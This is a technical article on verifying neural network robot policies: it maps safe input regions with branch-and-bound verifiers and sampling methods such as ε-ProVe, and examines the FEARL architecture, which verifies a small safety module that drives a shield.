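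SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition, helps show how much branching adds because it doesn't branch. It searches for counterexamples, tries one proof with tuned linear bounds, and stops if that fails. It proved 21 properties on a benchmark of small image classifiers, compared with 25 for the best tools. It proved 54 of 139 on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, and none of six on a set of control problems that cover the whole state space. One pass is least likely to be enough for the properties that matter when mapping safe regions.

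### One small box is much easier than a whole domain

The competition also includes VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 queries about it in both years. Mapping the safe regions of a robot's policy may still be difficult, even if the policy has only a few hundred parameters.

Each of those 18 queries concerns one image and small changes to its pixels. In such a small box, most units stay on one side of their switching point, so the network is almost linear and the lines are almost exact. In the toy policy, a box reaching 0.01 in each direction around a random point of the square has only about a 4 percent chance of touching the line g = d, where the second unit switches. Otherwise, the network is exactly linear in the box and one pass gives the exact answer. A box that covers the whole square always contains that line.

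Small boxes also cover very little of the input space. A common test on images with 3,072 values allows each value to change by 1/255 of its range in either direction. Such a box fills about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the space, so proofs for ten thousand images still leave almost all of it unchecked. This is acceptable for an image classifier because most of the space is noise that no camera will record. A robot with eight sensor readings can encounter a much larger share of its input space, and the map has to cover every input in that share.

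Even the small boxes can be too hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six image classifiers trained to be robust and verifiable, with 10,000 queries for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5 percent of the queries overall and on 14 percent for the worst network.

### Computing a set of safe inputs

A program can check whether a given box is safe, or it can work backward from the acceptable outputs to the inputs that produce them. This set of inputs is called the preimage.

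The exact method goes through the patterns of active and inactive units and computes the safe inputs for each. Each computation is easy because the network is linear within a pattern. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can construct the complete set of counterexamples in this way when a property fails. The method becomes difficult when there are many patterns. A Particle World policy has 32 hidden units and therefore at most 4.3 billion patterns, most of which never occur. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which raises the upper limit to 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number.

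Preimage approximation finds a region where every input is proved safe, though it may leave out some safe inputs. It uses the same lines as before. For the toy policy with α = 1, these gave m ≥ 0.2d − 0.1g over the whole square. Earlier we used only the smallest value of the right-hand side. Now we find where it is at least zero, which is wherever g ≤ 2d. Every input that satisfies this inequality is proved safe. In this example those inputs make up the entire safe set, so one pass finds the region that 1,024 boxes could only approximate.

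In general, the inequality captures only part of the safe set because the lines are not exact. Programs such as PREMAP therefore split the domain and compute an inequality for each part, which gives a set of flat-sided regions. The union of these regions is a proved under-approximation of the safe inputs. Stopping early makes the union smaller, but it still contains only safe inputs.

Ordinary verifiers have started to use the same information. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN now cuts away the part of a box that its current bounds have already proved and continues with the rest. This more than halves the problem size and the running time when it verifies neural controllers for stability.

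If the map has to consist of boxes, much depends on where the cuts go. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, let samples decide. Their program keeps a list of undecided boxes and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose the undecided box that the input is most likely to fall into.
2. Draw sample points in it. If some are safe and some unsafe, favour points whose outputs are close to the limit.
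3. Fit a decision tree to these points, so that its cuts follow the boundary between safe and unsafe.
4. Try to prove each leaf of the tree entirely safe or entirely unsafe with CROWN, the linear bound method on which α,β-CROWN builds. Put the rest back on the list.

The program stops when the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen threshold. The samples only determine where to cut, and every box on the safe list has been proved safe, so a misleading sample wastes time but doesn't affect soundness. Li and colleagues tested the program on ACAS Xu and on a rocket-landing controller, and measured speedups of up to ten times over basic branch and bound. They prove that it always finishes, but not how many boxes it will need, and the count from the boundary argument above still applies.

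Weighting boxes by probability suits a shield because the certified share of the input space is a poor guide to how often the shield will run. If the probabilities matched the inputs the robot receives, the total probability of the safe boxes would be the share of steps in which the shield can stay off. Li and colleagues assume normally distributed inputs, which is reasonable for sensor noise around one known state but not for a robot that moves through a building.

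Marzari and colleagues simplify the task in another way, by looking for boxes that lie inside the safe set, have sides of at least a chosen length ε, and together cover as much of the safe set as possible. The minimum length keeps very thin boxes off the list. Their algorithm, ε-ProVe, uses sampling instead of proof.

### What verifiers can do in competition

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on eight benchmarks. An instance is one network with one property and a time limit.

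| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Region in each query | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | whole domain | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Safety certificates for control | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | whole state space | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 203,000 | pieces of the domain | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | parts of the state space | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
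| Quadrotor stability | 6 | 275 | shells around the target state | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Power grid | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 | surroundings of one load profile | 63 of 69 | 68 of 69 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | surroundings of one image | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 images | 150,528 | 138 million | surroundings of one image | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Several tools handled lattice networks with millions of parameters over their whole domain, because those networks have only two inputs. The quadrotor benchmark has 275 parameters and six inputs, and in 2025 only α,β-CROWN solved any of its instances. In 2026 a second tool solved all 80 instances, and no other competitor proved any of the 68 properties that hold.

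ACAS Xu gives the best view of progress over time. The original queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, many of them in about two seconds.

The safety certificates are closest to what a shield needs. Each network combines a control policy, a model of the machine's motion, and a certificate that marks a set of states as safe. The verifier has to prove that this set contains no forbidden state and is invariant, meaning that the machine never leaves it. Kaulen and colleagues stress that the proof must cover the whole state space, unlike in most other benchmarks. One tool solved all 12 instances in 2025, and three tools did in 2026.

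One of those three, Vibecheck, is new. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It came second overall, solving 3,108 instances to α,β-CROWN's 3,164, and had no incorrect results. Evidently, a competitive verifier no longer takes a specialised team years to write. The leading tools still use the same method, though, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

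For a map, a wrong proof is much worse than a timeout. In 2025 the organisers included a benchmark in which every property was false but the counterexamples were hard to find. CORA returned 18 false proofs and NeuralSAT, which came second that year, returned 12. α,β-CROWN returned none. Such mistakes are normally hard to notice because somebody has to find a counterexample to expose them. A cautious engineer would have a second verifier check the boxes where the shield will be off.

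All of these results concern the existence problem. The competition does not include listing safe regions, and its control benchmarks in the table have at most six inputs. Mapping the safe regions takes thousands of queries. At two seconds each, 60,000 boxes would take 33 hours on one machine, or about 13 minutes on 160. This is feasible for a small policy with eight inputs, and smaller boxes should be faster to check than full ACAS Xu queries. At a resolution of 0.1, the 10⁷ boundary boxes in eight dimensions would take the 160 machines a day and a half. In 22 dimensions, the boundary boxes would take about 400 billion years, so a faster verifier would not solve the problem. The map would have to be much coarser, or the boundary would have to depend on only a few of the inputs.

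## Estimating safe regions by sampling

Running a small network on one input takes microseconds, while proving a property for a whole box of inputs can take seconds or hours. ε-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues developed to list safe regions, therefore tests each box on a few thousand random inputs. It can list the safe regions of a policy with 22 input variables in about a minute, but a small part of any listed box may be unsafe. The guarantee is only statistical unless a verifier such as Marabou checks the boxes afterwards.

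### Sorting boxes by their samples

ε-ProVe first turns the property into a single number that is negative when the property fails. For the toy policy, this is the margin m = d − y, the free distance that remains after the step. If a network scores several actions, an extra output layer can compute the difference between two scores. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Take a box from the undecided list, which at first contains only the whole input domain.
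2. Draw n random inputs from the box, run the network on each, and note the smallest and largest margins.
3. If the smallest margin is zero or more, put the box on the safe list. If the largest is negative, put the box on the unsafe list.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in two and return both halves to the undecided list.

Boxes that are still mixed when they reach a minimum side length ε stay off the safe list.

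The smallest of a few thousand sampled margins lies slightly above the true minimum, so sampling can certify a region that isn't entirely safe. Range arithmetic errs in the opposite direction because it underestimates the smallest margin.

The samples are also useful for choosing where to cut. On one ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, cutting a randomly chosen input at the median of its safe samples gave 22,853 safe boxes in 260 seconds. Choosing the cut that best separated safe from unsafe samples gave 2,462 boxes in 27 seconds.

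### How many samples each box needs

If the safe share of a box is below R, a random input from the box is safe with a probability below R, and n independent random inputs are all safe with a probability below Rⁿ. When a box passes the test, we can therefore state with confidence 1 − Rⁿ that at least a share R of it is safe. This is a special case of a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks about the smallest and largest values in a sample. The guarantee holds for any network, whatever its input dimension.

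A map contains many boxes, and any of them could have passed by luck. If m boxes must all meet the limit with an overall confidence α, we need (1 − Rⁿ)^m ≥ α. Solving for n gives

n ≥ log_R(1 − α^(1/m)).

Marzari and colleagues choose R = 99.5% and α = 99.9%. For m = 10,000 boxes, α^(1/m) differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁷, so

n ≥ ln(10⁻⁷) / ln(0.995) ≈ 3,216.

A single box would need 1,379 samples, and each tenfold increase in the number of boxes adds only about 460. Reducing the permitted unsafe share from 0.5 to 0.05 percent has a much larger effect, multiplying the number of samples by ten, to about 32,000 per box. Testing only 100 samples is almost worthless for a 0.5 percent limit, because a box that is 0.5 percent unsafe passes about 61 percent of the time.

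The experiments use 3,500 samples per box. A weak point in the theorem is that m only has to cover the boxes on the finished lists, although any box the algorithm tests could pass by luck. The effect is small because n depends on the logarithm of m. The experiments allow 18 successive splits, so the algorithm tests at most 524,287 boxes. Even if it tested all of them, 3,500 samples per box would give an overall confidence of 98.7 percent.

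### How close the estimates come

Marzari and colleagues ran ε-ProVe on three small networks with two inputs, three robot navigation networks with 22 inputs, and several ACAS Xu networks with five inputs. The table shows eight of the 42 cases. The loss is the part of the safe volume that the map misses.

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Certified by sampling | Actually safe | Loss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
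| Small network 20 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.74% | 0.4 s |
| Small network 56 | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% (exact) | 1.75% | 0.3 s |
| Small network 68 | 2 | 252 | 31.07% | 31.72% (exact) | 2.07% | 0.3 s |
| Navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% (estimate) | 4.24% | 60.6 s |
| Navigation 3 | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% (estimate) | 5.33% | 75.5 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% (estimate) | 1.81% | 26.9 s |
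| ACAS Xu 4.9 | 5 | 601 | 99.62% | 99.85% (estimate) | 0.23% | 4.3 s |
| ACAS Xu 5.8 | 5 | 2,357 | 95.15% | 97.74% (estimate) | 2.65% | 27.5 s |

Exact counting took between 196 and 234 minutes for the two-input networks, so ε-ProVe was tens of thousands of times faster. Exact counting was infeasible for the larger networks, so the comparison figure is an estimate from a million random inputs. This estimate is accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point and takes about half a second. Plain sampling is therefore the faster way to estimate how much of the domain is safe, and ε-ProVe is worth its extra time only because it also locates the safe parts.

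The mean loss over all 42 cases is 1.27 percent. Five of these cases are safe throughout, so no loss was possible in them, and the mean over the other 37 is 1.44 percent.

A small loss can still greatly enlarge the region a shield covers. For ACAS Xu 2.1, the map leaves 2.53 percent of the domain uncertified when only 0.75 percent is unsafe, so the shield would cover more than three times the necessary volume. For the first navigation network, the loss is greater, but the uncertified region is only 9 percent larger than necessary.

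### The unsafe part of a safe box

With R = 99.5%, up to 0.5 percent of each certified box may be unsafe. All 3,500 samples will miss an unsafe pocket about 3 percent of the time if it fills 0.1 percent of the box (0.999³⁵⁰⁰), and about 70 percent of the time if it fills 0.01 percent.

The toy policy has such a pocket if we move the edge of its certified half from d = 0.5 to d = 0.49. A thin triangle of unsafe inputs near d = 0.49 and g = 1 then fills 0.02 percent of the new box. A verifier would always find this triangle and would not certify the box, but ε-ProVe would list the box as safe about half the time.

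To see how often this happens, Marzari and colleagues applied exact counting to all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had certified for the third small network. Two contained unsafe inputs, which filled 0.03 percent of one box and 0.05 percent of the other, compared with the permitted 0.5 percent. A separate verifier confirmed the result for two larger networks that ε-ProVe had found entirely safe.

Violations can be severe even when the unsafe share is low. In the toy policy's corner the robot overshoots by at most 0.002, but a steeper network could overshoot by much more in a region of the same size. Wilks's result doesn't limit the size of the violations that the samples miss, as Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) note in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*. They use extreme value statistics to add limits that hold with high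 probability. Their own method samples inside a verifier to estimate each neuron's range. These ranges are narrower than worst-case ones, so linear bound propagation can use tighter bounds. On image classifiers, the method certified input changes up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case analysis could, with at least 99 percent confidence instead of certainty.

### The safe volume that sampling can miss

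The theorem behind ε-ProVe also guarantees a minimum coverage of the safe set. Suppose the safe set consists of boxes whose sides are all at least k cells long on a grid with spacing ε over the input space. ε-ProVe returns only boxes whose edges lie on the grid, so a safe box that lies off the grid can lose up to one cell at each end of every side. At least (k − 2)/k of each side remains, so the guaranteed share of the safe volume is ((k − 2)/k)^d, where d is the number of inputs, not the free distance.

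For k = 10, this is 64 percent with two inputs, 33 percent with five and 0.7 percent with 22. The measured losses never exceeded 6 percent, even with 22 inputs. The formula assumes that every safe box has the smallest permitted size and is badly positioned in every direction, which rarely happens. In the navigation networks, 18 splits are too few to cut all 22 inputs, so every box spans the full range of at least four inputs and loses nothing in those directions.

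The guarantee also requires R > 1 − ε^d. Without this condition, ε-ProVe might draw only unsafe samples from a large box and discard the box along with a safe cell inside it. The cell has volume ε^d, and the condition ensures that this is large enough for at least one sample to land in the cell with high probability.

The settings used in the experiments cannot meet this condition for more than a few inputs. If every side of a safe box is at least kε long and the domain has side length 1, then ε is at most 1/k. The theorem needs k to be at least 3, so ε^d is at most (1/3)^d. With R = 99.5%, ε^d must exceed 0.005. This is possible with four inputs, since (1/3)⁴ ≈ 0.012, but not with five, since (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.004. For k = 10, the limit is two inputs. The coverage guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the ACAS Xu and navigation results.

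More samples would not help much. With 22 inputs and k = 3, the condition requires about 500 billion samples per box, and even then only 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of the safe volume is guaranteed to be covered. It would be better to keep splitting boxes down to the minimum size instead of discarding any as unsafe. This makes the condition unnecessary but wastes time on regions that contain nothing safe.

Most ReLU networks also have safe sets with slanted boundaries, which no finite collection of boxes fills exactly, so no value of k applies to them. The small losses in the table are good evidence that ε-ProVe works well on networks like these, but they don't follow from the theorem. Missing safe volume only makes the shield run more often.

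### From unsafe volume to unsafe steps

If 0.5 percent of the volume is unsafe, the share of time steps in which the robot is unsafe may be higher or lower than 0.5 percent, because the robot may visit the unsafe regions more or less often than their size suggests. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) derives a bound that relates the unsafe share of the volume to the share of unsafe time steps, for a system in which a small verified network chooses the final action of a large robot model.

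Scale the input space so that its total volume is 1, and let the visit density describe how the robot's time is spread over it. The density is 1 everywhere if the robot visits all inputs equally often, and 10 where it spends ten times as much time as that. The time spent in the unsafe pockets is at most the peak density times their volume. Their volume is at most ρ times the certified volume, where ρ = 1 − R is the permitted unsafe share. Assuming that the shield prevents every violation outside the certified region, this gives

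violation rate ≤ ρ × peak density × certified volume.

The bound holds at the same confidence level as the sampling procedure. With ρ = 0.5% and a certified volume of 0.8, the violation rate is at most 0.4%, or two steps in a 500-step episode, if the robot visits all inputs equally often. With a peak density of 10, the bound rises to 4%. At a peak density of 250, it reaches 100%, which is uninformative because it holds for any policy.

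Such peaks are normal when there are many inputs. If a robot uses only half the range of each of its eight inputs, it stays within 1/256 of the space. The average density there is 256, so the peak is at least 256 and the bound is useless. With 22 inputs, using half of each range gives a peak of at least about 4.2 million. If every episode starts from exactly the same input, the peak is infinite.

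Stricter sampling can still give a useful bound for eight inputs. If the peak density is 256, keeping the violation rate to at most 0.1 percent requires a ρ of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which takes roughly 3.3 million samples per box. For 22 inputs and a peak density of 4.2 million, the same rate would take 54 billion samples per box. Engineers also have to know the peak density, which is hard to estimate because it depends on the places the robot visits most.

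The actual violation rate is probably far below the bound in most cases, since to approach it the robot would have to spend its time in the pockets that the samples missed. But the sampling procedure doesn't rule this out. A robot that always passes the same doorway may meet the same unsafe input on every trip.

We could avoid the density problem by drawing samples from the robot's own runs. If 1,379 independent samples contained no violation, the violation rate would be below 0.5 percent with 99.9 percent confidence. However, this is ordinary testing, and the result applies only to the environment in which the runs took place. Inputs from the same run are also not independent.

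*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) applies a related idea to policies with memory, which choose actions based on the current input and an internal state that summarises the past. Most internal states in a box around the possible values are ones that no sequence of events could produce, so a verifier that covers the whole box may raise false alarms. The method learns from the policy's own runs which internal states are realistic, then estimates what fraction of those lead to an unwanted action. The resulting probability for a given situation helps compare policies but doesn't show a shield which regions are safe.

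### Newer probabilistic verifiers

ε-ProVe often returns thousands of boxes, which makes the map slow to search. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, address this with RF-ProVe, which trains many shallow decision trees on 20,000 labelled samples. Each tree cuts the input space differently, and the program collects the boxes that contain only samples with the desired output. It then draws new samples from every box that has too few and discards the box if any of them fails.

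The following table compares RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and with PREMAP, which proves its regions correct. The tasks are collision avoidance, a lunar lander and an aircraft rejoining a formation. In each task, the programs look for the inputs where the network chooses a given action. Coverage is the share of those inputs that a program finds, and error is the share of the volume of its regions where the network chooses a different action.

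| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| Collision avoidance | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| Collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
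| Formation flight | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Formation flight | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Formation flight | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe was the only method to reach the target of 90 percent in formation flight, where ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. The exact check of 252 boxes suggested that ε-ProVe's error stays far below the permitted 0.5 percent, but on the lunar lander it reached that limit. Without the second round of sampling, RF-ProVe's error would have been about 3.5 percent on both harder tasks.

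RF-ProVe's stated confidence of 99.9 percent applies to each box separately, because its sample size doesn't account for the number of boxes. For 136 boxes, the joint confidence may be as low as 87 percent. RF-ProVe's compact lists could also be a poor starting point for a later proof, because a verifier rejects any box that contains even one unsafe input. An error of 0.3 percent spread over 136 large boxes could cause most of them to fail. In the 252-box check, a verifier would have rejected only two boxes.

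Other recent methods compute probabilities without statistical error. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) distinguishes them from "probably sound" methods such as ε-ProVe. Its program splits the input space into boxes and uses linear bounds to prove boxes safe or unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the probability of safe behaviour, and 1 minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper limit. Both limits are valid whenever the user stops the program. On an ACAS Xu robustness problem, the program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

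The decision-tree method of Li and colleagues computes the same kind of limits, using samples only to choose the cuts. Seven of the ACAS Xu networks in their experiments also appear in the ε-ProVe results, which allows a rough estimate of how much longer proof takes. ε-ProVe certified between 96 and 99 percent of the input volume in 7 to 26 seconds. Li and colleagues proved safety for between 91 and 96 percent of the probability in 155 to 386 seconds on a graphics processor. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because ε-ProVe treats all inputs as equally likely, while Li and colleagues assume a normal distribution. Still, it seems reasonable to spend a few extra minutes of computation before deployment to know that the shield is never off at an unsafe input.

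The computation needed rises quickly with the number of inputs. On a nine-input rocket-landing controller, the same method left 8 to 65 percent of the probability undecided after 13 to 34 seconds. It stopped splitting boxes once their probability fell below one in a thousand, so a longer run would have settled more of them.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons instead of inputs. For each combination of active and inactive neurons, it computes linear bounds and the probability that an input satisfies them. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, and it outperformed earlier methods on problems with medium to large numbers of inputs, including image classifiers. Its output is a probability, but each piece that counts towards the lower bound on that probability is a flat-sided region in which the network provably behaves as required. In principle, a shield could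 use these regions as its map if the robot can search them quickly enough.

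## Verifying a small safety module inside a large policy

The methods described so far handle policies with a few dozen inputs at most. A robot that follows instructions such as "go to the red circle" has to process language and camera images, which takes networks with hundreds of thousands of inputs and hundreds of millions of weights. No current verifier can map the safe regions of such a network. Corsi and colleagues avoid this problem in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, the source of the violation-rate bound in the previous section. Their architecture, FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), is designed so that only a small part of the policy needs a guarantee.

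### Splitting the policy in two

The first part of FEARL, the controller, can be as large as the task requires. It compresses the image and the instruction into a list of numbers between −1 and 1, called the context vector. The second part, the safety module, takes in the context vector and the readings of a few safety sensors, such as laser distances or the robot's position, and picks the action. It has only two layers of 32 units, and engineers verify only this part.

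This works because many safety requirements don't depend on the image or the instruction. A robot needs vision and language to choose which object to approach, but it needs only distances to tell whether a step forward would hit something. Each property therefore specifies a region of sensor readings and the actions forbidden there, whatever the context vector is. For example, the indoor robot must not turn left or drive forward when the fourth and fifth of its 11 laser readings are both below 20 centimetres.

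In the toy policy, d could be the sensor reading and g the context, with a large model estimating the distance to the goal from a camera image. The step is safe whenever g ≤ 2d. Since g never exceeds 1, the step is safe for every possible g when d = 0.6. A wrong estimate from the large model may send the robot to the wrong place, but it can't make the robot drive into the obstacle.

At d = 0.3 the step is safe only if g is at most 0.6. FEARL's map covers sensor readings and context together, so the shield can stay off for small values of g and turn on for large ones. The lookup uses whatever context the large model has produced, so a proved map would still be valid even if the model hallucinated. The context must be bounded, because if g could be arbitrarily large, no distance would be safe for every context.

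Corsi and colleagues tested FEARL in three simulated environments. In Playground, an agent moves through a square arena to one of three coloured circles, and its safety sensors report its two coordinates. The indoor task uses a wheeled robot, the Hello Robot Stretch 2, with 11 laser beams and either of two controllers. One is custom-built and produces a readable context with the target, the positions of all three goals, and the robot's position and heading. The other is SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model (a network trained to turn images and instructions into robot actions). In the outdoor task, a four-legged Unitree GO2 uses its position and heading to stay inside its workspace.

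### How much of the input space ε-ProVe certified

The team extended ε-ProVe to handle the context and several properties at once, and applied it to the safety module alone.

| Environment | Sensor inputs | Context inputs | Certified by sampling | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 2 | 64 | 99.4% | 23 s |
| Indoor, custom controller | 11 | 12 | 78.9% | 25 min |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 | 16 | 91.2% | 45 min |
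| Outdoor | 3 | 128 | 82.7% | 55 min |

The number of inputs doesn't determine the time. Playground has almost three times as many inputs as the indoor task with the custom controller, but its map took 23 seconds, compared with 25 minutes for the indoor task. Playground's properties are simple (don't move towards a wall that is already close), and the module seems to have learned them so well that few boxes needed cutting.

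The percentages are harder to interpret because no action is forbidden in much of the input space, so the module is safe there whatever it does. The properties apply to 36 percent of positions in Playground and to 25 percent of combinations of position and heading outdoors. The paper describes the certified volume as a share of the whole input domain. If that description is right, the outdoor map may cover as little as 31 percent of the inputs where the module could break a property.

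Indoors, less than 1 percent of all possible laser scans trigger any property, yet 21 percent of the domain is uncertified with the custom controller. Either the boxes are too coarse to separate risky scans from harmless ones, or the 21 percent refers only to the regions the properties apply to. The first explanation is plausible because the algorithm makes at most 20 successive cuts and the module has 23 inputs.

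These regions are based on sampling, and up to 0.5 percent of a region may be unsafe. Taking 3,500 samples per box supports the stated 99.99 percent confidence for up to about 4,200 boxes. Twenty successive cuts can produce about a million boxes, which would lower the joint confidence to 97.5 percent.

Sampling also weakens the guarantee that a property holds for every context. The custom controller uses three of its 12 numbers to indicate one of three targets, so real contexts cluster around three points in those dimensions and could, in principle, all lie in the unsafe 0.5 percent. An error in the large model could then lead to an unsafe action with the shield off. The safety module is small enough for a verifier to check the property for every context instead of a sample.

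### Success and violations in simulation

| Environment | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.74% |

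The split policies can evidently learn these tasks, although the results don't show how much the split reduces performance. With the shield, there were no violations in any environment. The figures are averages over three random seeds. If each seed had 100 test episodes, zero violations in 300 episodes would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 1 percent. That isn't far below the custom indoor policy's 1.3 percent without a shield.

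In Playground, the shield replaced some actions even though the unshielded policy never left the arena. The property is stricter than a ban on leaving the arena, since it forbids moving towards a wall about ten steps before the agent would cross it.

The SmolVLA policy lost 12 percentage points of success although the shield replaced only 1.13 percent of its actions. Indoor episodes can last 500 steps, so this rate amounts to five or six replacements in a full-length episode, compared with 0.6 for the custom controller. (Outdoor episodes end after 40 steps, so the outdoor rate of 0.74 percent means about 0.3 replacements.)

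Replacing one action can also affect many later steps. The robot may end up in a position it rarely encountered in training, or the policy may keep steering back towards the same obstacle until time runs out. The published figures don't show which happened. The policy lost more than four successes in this task for every violation the shield prevented.

### The trial on a real robot

The team then put a version of the indoor policy on a physical Stretch 2, in an area of 2.5 by 1.8 metres with three goals marked on the floor. This version gets the instruction through a language model, the robot's position from an external tracking system, and the 11 distances from the onboard laser. It does not use the overhead image. The team did not retrain the policy for the real robot.

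With the shield, the robot reached the goal in 11 of 18 episodes (61.1 percent) and never collided. Without it, the success rate was the same, but the robot collided in 27.8 percent of episodes, or five of 18. If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall in the unshielded group only about 2 percent of the time, so the shield very probably helped. But 18 episodes is a small sample, and zero collisions is still compatible with a true collision rate of about 15 percent at 95 percent confidence.

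If a collision counts as a failure, the shield replaced five crashes with five episodes in which the robot stayed safe but didn't reach its goal.

In one failure, the tracking system reported a wrong position, and the robot lost its way but kept avoiding obstacles. The split is designed to produce this behaviour, because the position reaches the module only through the context, while the properties depend on the laser.

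The shield was active in 7.8 percent of steps. The paper uses both "activates" and "intervenes" for this figure, so it could be the activation rate or the override rate. If it is the override rate, it is about seven times the highest rate in simulation.

The verification settings reported for this trial are inconsistent. Corsi and colleagues report that ε-ProVe certified 77.1 percent of the domain with 97.6 percent confidence, using 100 samples per box and allowing up to 0.5 percent of each box to be unsafe. By Wilks's formula, 100 samples give a confidence of 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent, for a single box, and less for several boxes jointly. Reaching 97.6 percent for one box would take about 745 samples, or 100 samples if up to 3.7 percent of the box could be unsafe. The stated confidence matches 3,500 samples per box and a million boxes, so it may belong to a different setting. The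 collision counts are unaffected, but the map used in the trial has weaker statistical support than the stated figures suggest.

### Impossible contexts and invisible hazards

Requiring a property to hold for every context protects against errors in the large model, but it also covers contexts that never occur. The custom controller's context includes the robot's position and heading, and most combinations of these with a laser scan are contradictory, such as a robot that faces a wall at close range but measures three metres of free space ahead. Training did not include such inputs, and the module may choose forbidden actions on them. With at most 20 cuts, every box in the outdoor map spans the full range of at least 111 of the 131 inputs, so a few impossible contexts can keep a whole box uncertified.

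The toy policy shows how much caution this can add. It is safe for every g up to 1 only if d is at least 0.5. If the goal were never more than 0.5 away in practice, the policy would be safe whenever d is at least 0.25, and the shield could stay off for three quarters of the sensor's range instead of half.

FEARL also covers only hazards that its safety sensors can measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup that should not stand near the edge of a table. The properties can also miss ordinary obstacles. In Mapless Navigation, the laser beams are 18 degrees apart, and the property for obstacles straight ahead applies only when three neighbouring readings are all below 20 centimetres, so a pole 20 centimetres ahead that is less than about 12 centimetres wide would not trigger it.

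A robot sometimes has to react before a hazard exists. In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-legged robot among fixtures that fall and objects that lose their support after an impact. A vision-language model predicts which objects will move and when, and the system keeps the robot at least a statistical margin away from the predicted positions. With this system, 99.3 percent of episodes were safe, compared with 43.3 percent for a safety filter that used only the current positions of obstacles. However, safety again depends on the large model's predictions, which FEARL was designed to avoid.

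An older design addresses both impossible contexts and properties about images. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied a network developed by Audi that computes from camera images where a car should drive next. They verified only its last layers. They recorded the range of input values to those layers that occurred on the training data, for example between −0.1 and 0.6 for one neuron, and proved properties for that range rather than for every possible input. A monitor in the car raises a warning when a value falls outside the recorded range.

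To express a condition such as "the road bends to the right", the team trained a small classifier that reads the same late layers as the rest of the network. They then used the verifier to check whether the network could suggest steering left when the classifier detected a right bend. They proved that it never suggests steering far to the left in that case, but could not prove that it never suggests going straight. The proof does not cover images where the classifier misses a right bend. For other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the classifier did little better than chance, probably because the late layers no longer contain that information.

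Engineers could combine the recorded range with a shield by verifying FEARL's module only for contexts within the range and switching on the shield whenever the context leaves it. This would not reduce safety, because every context outside the range would count as uncertified. How much this saves depends on how closely the range fits the real contexts. Cheng and colleagues found that recording the minimum and maximum of each neuron was often too coarse, so they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) illustrates the same weakness with a single box that also encloses values from unfamiliar inputs.

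### Verifying a smaller copy

Another way around the size barrier is to distill the large policy into a small model that imitates it, and then verify the small model. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that extracts decision trees from neural policies for this purpose. If the robot still uses the large policy, however, the proof covers only the small model, and someone has to show that the two behave alike.

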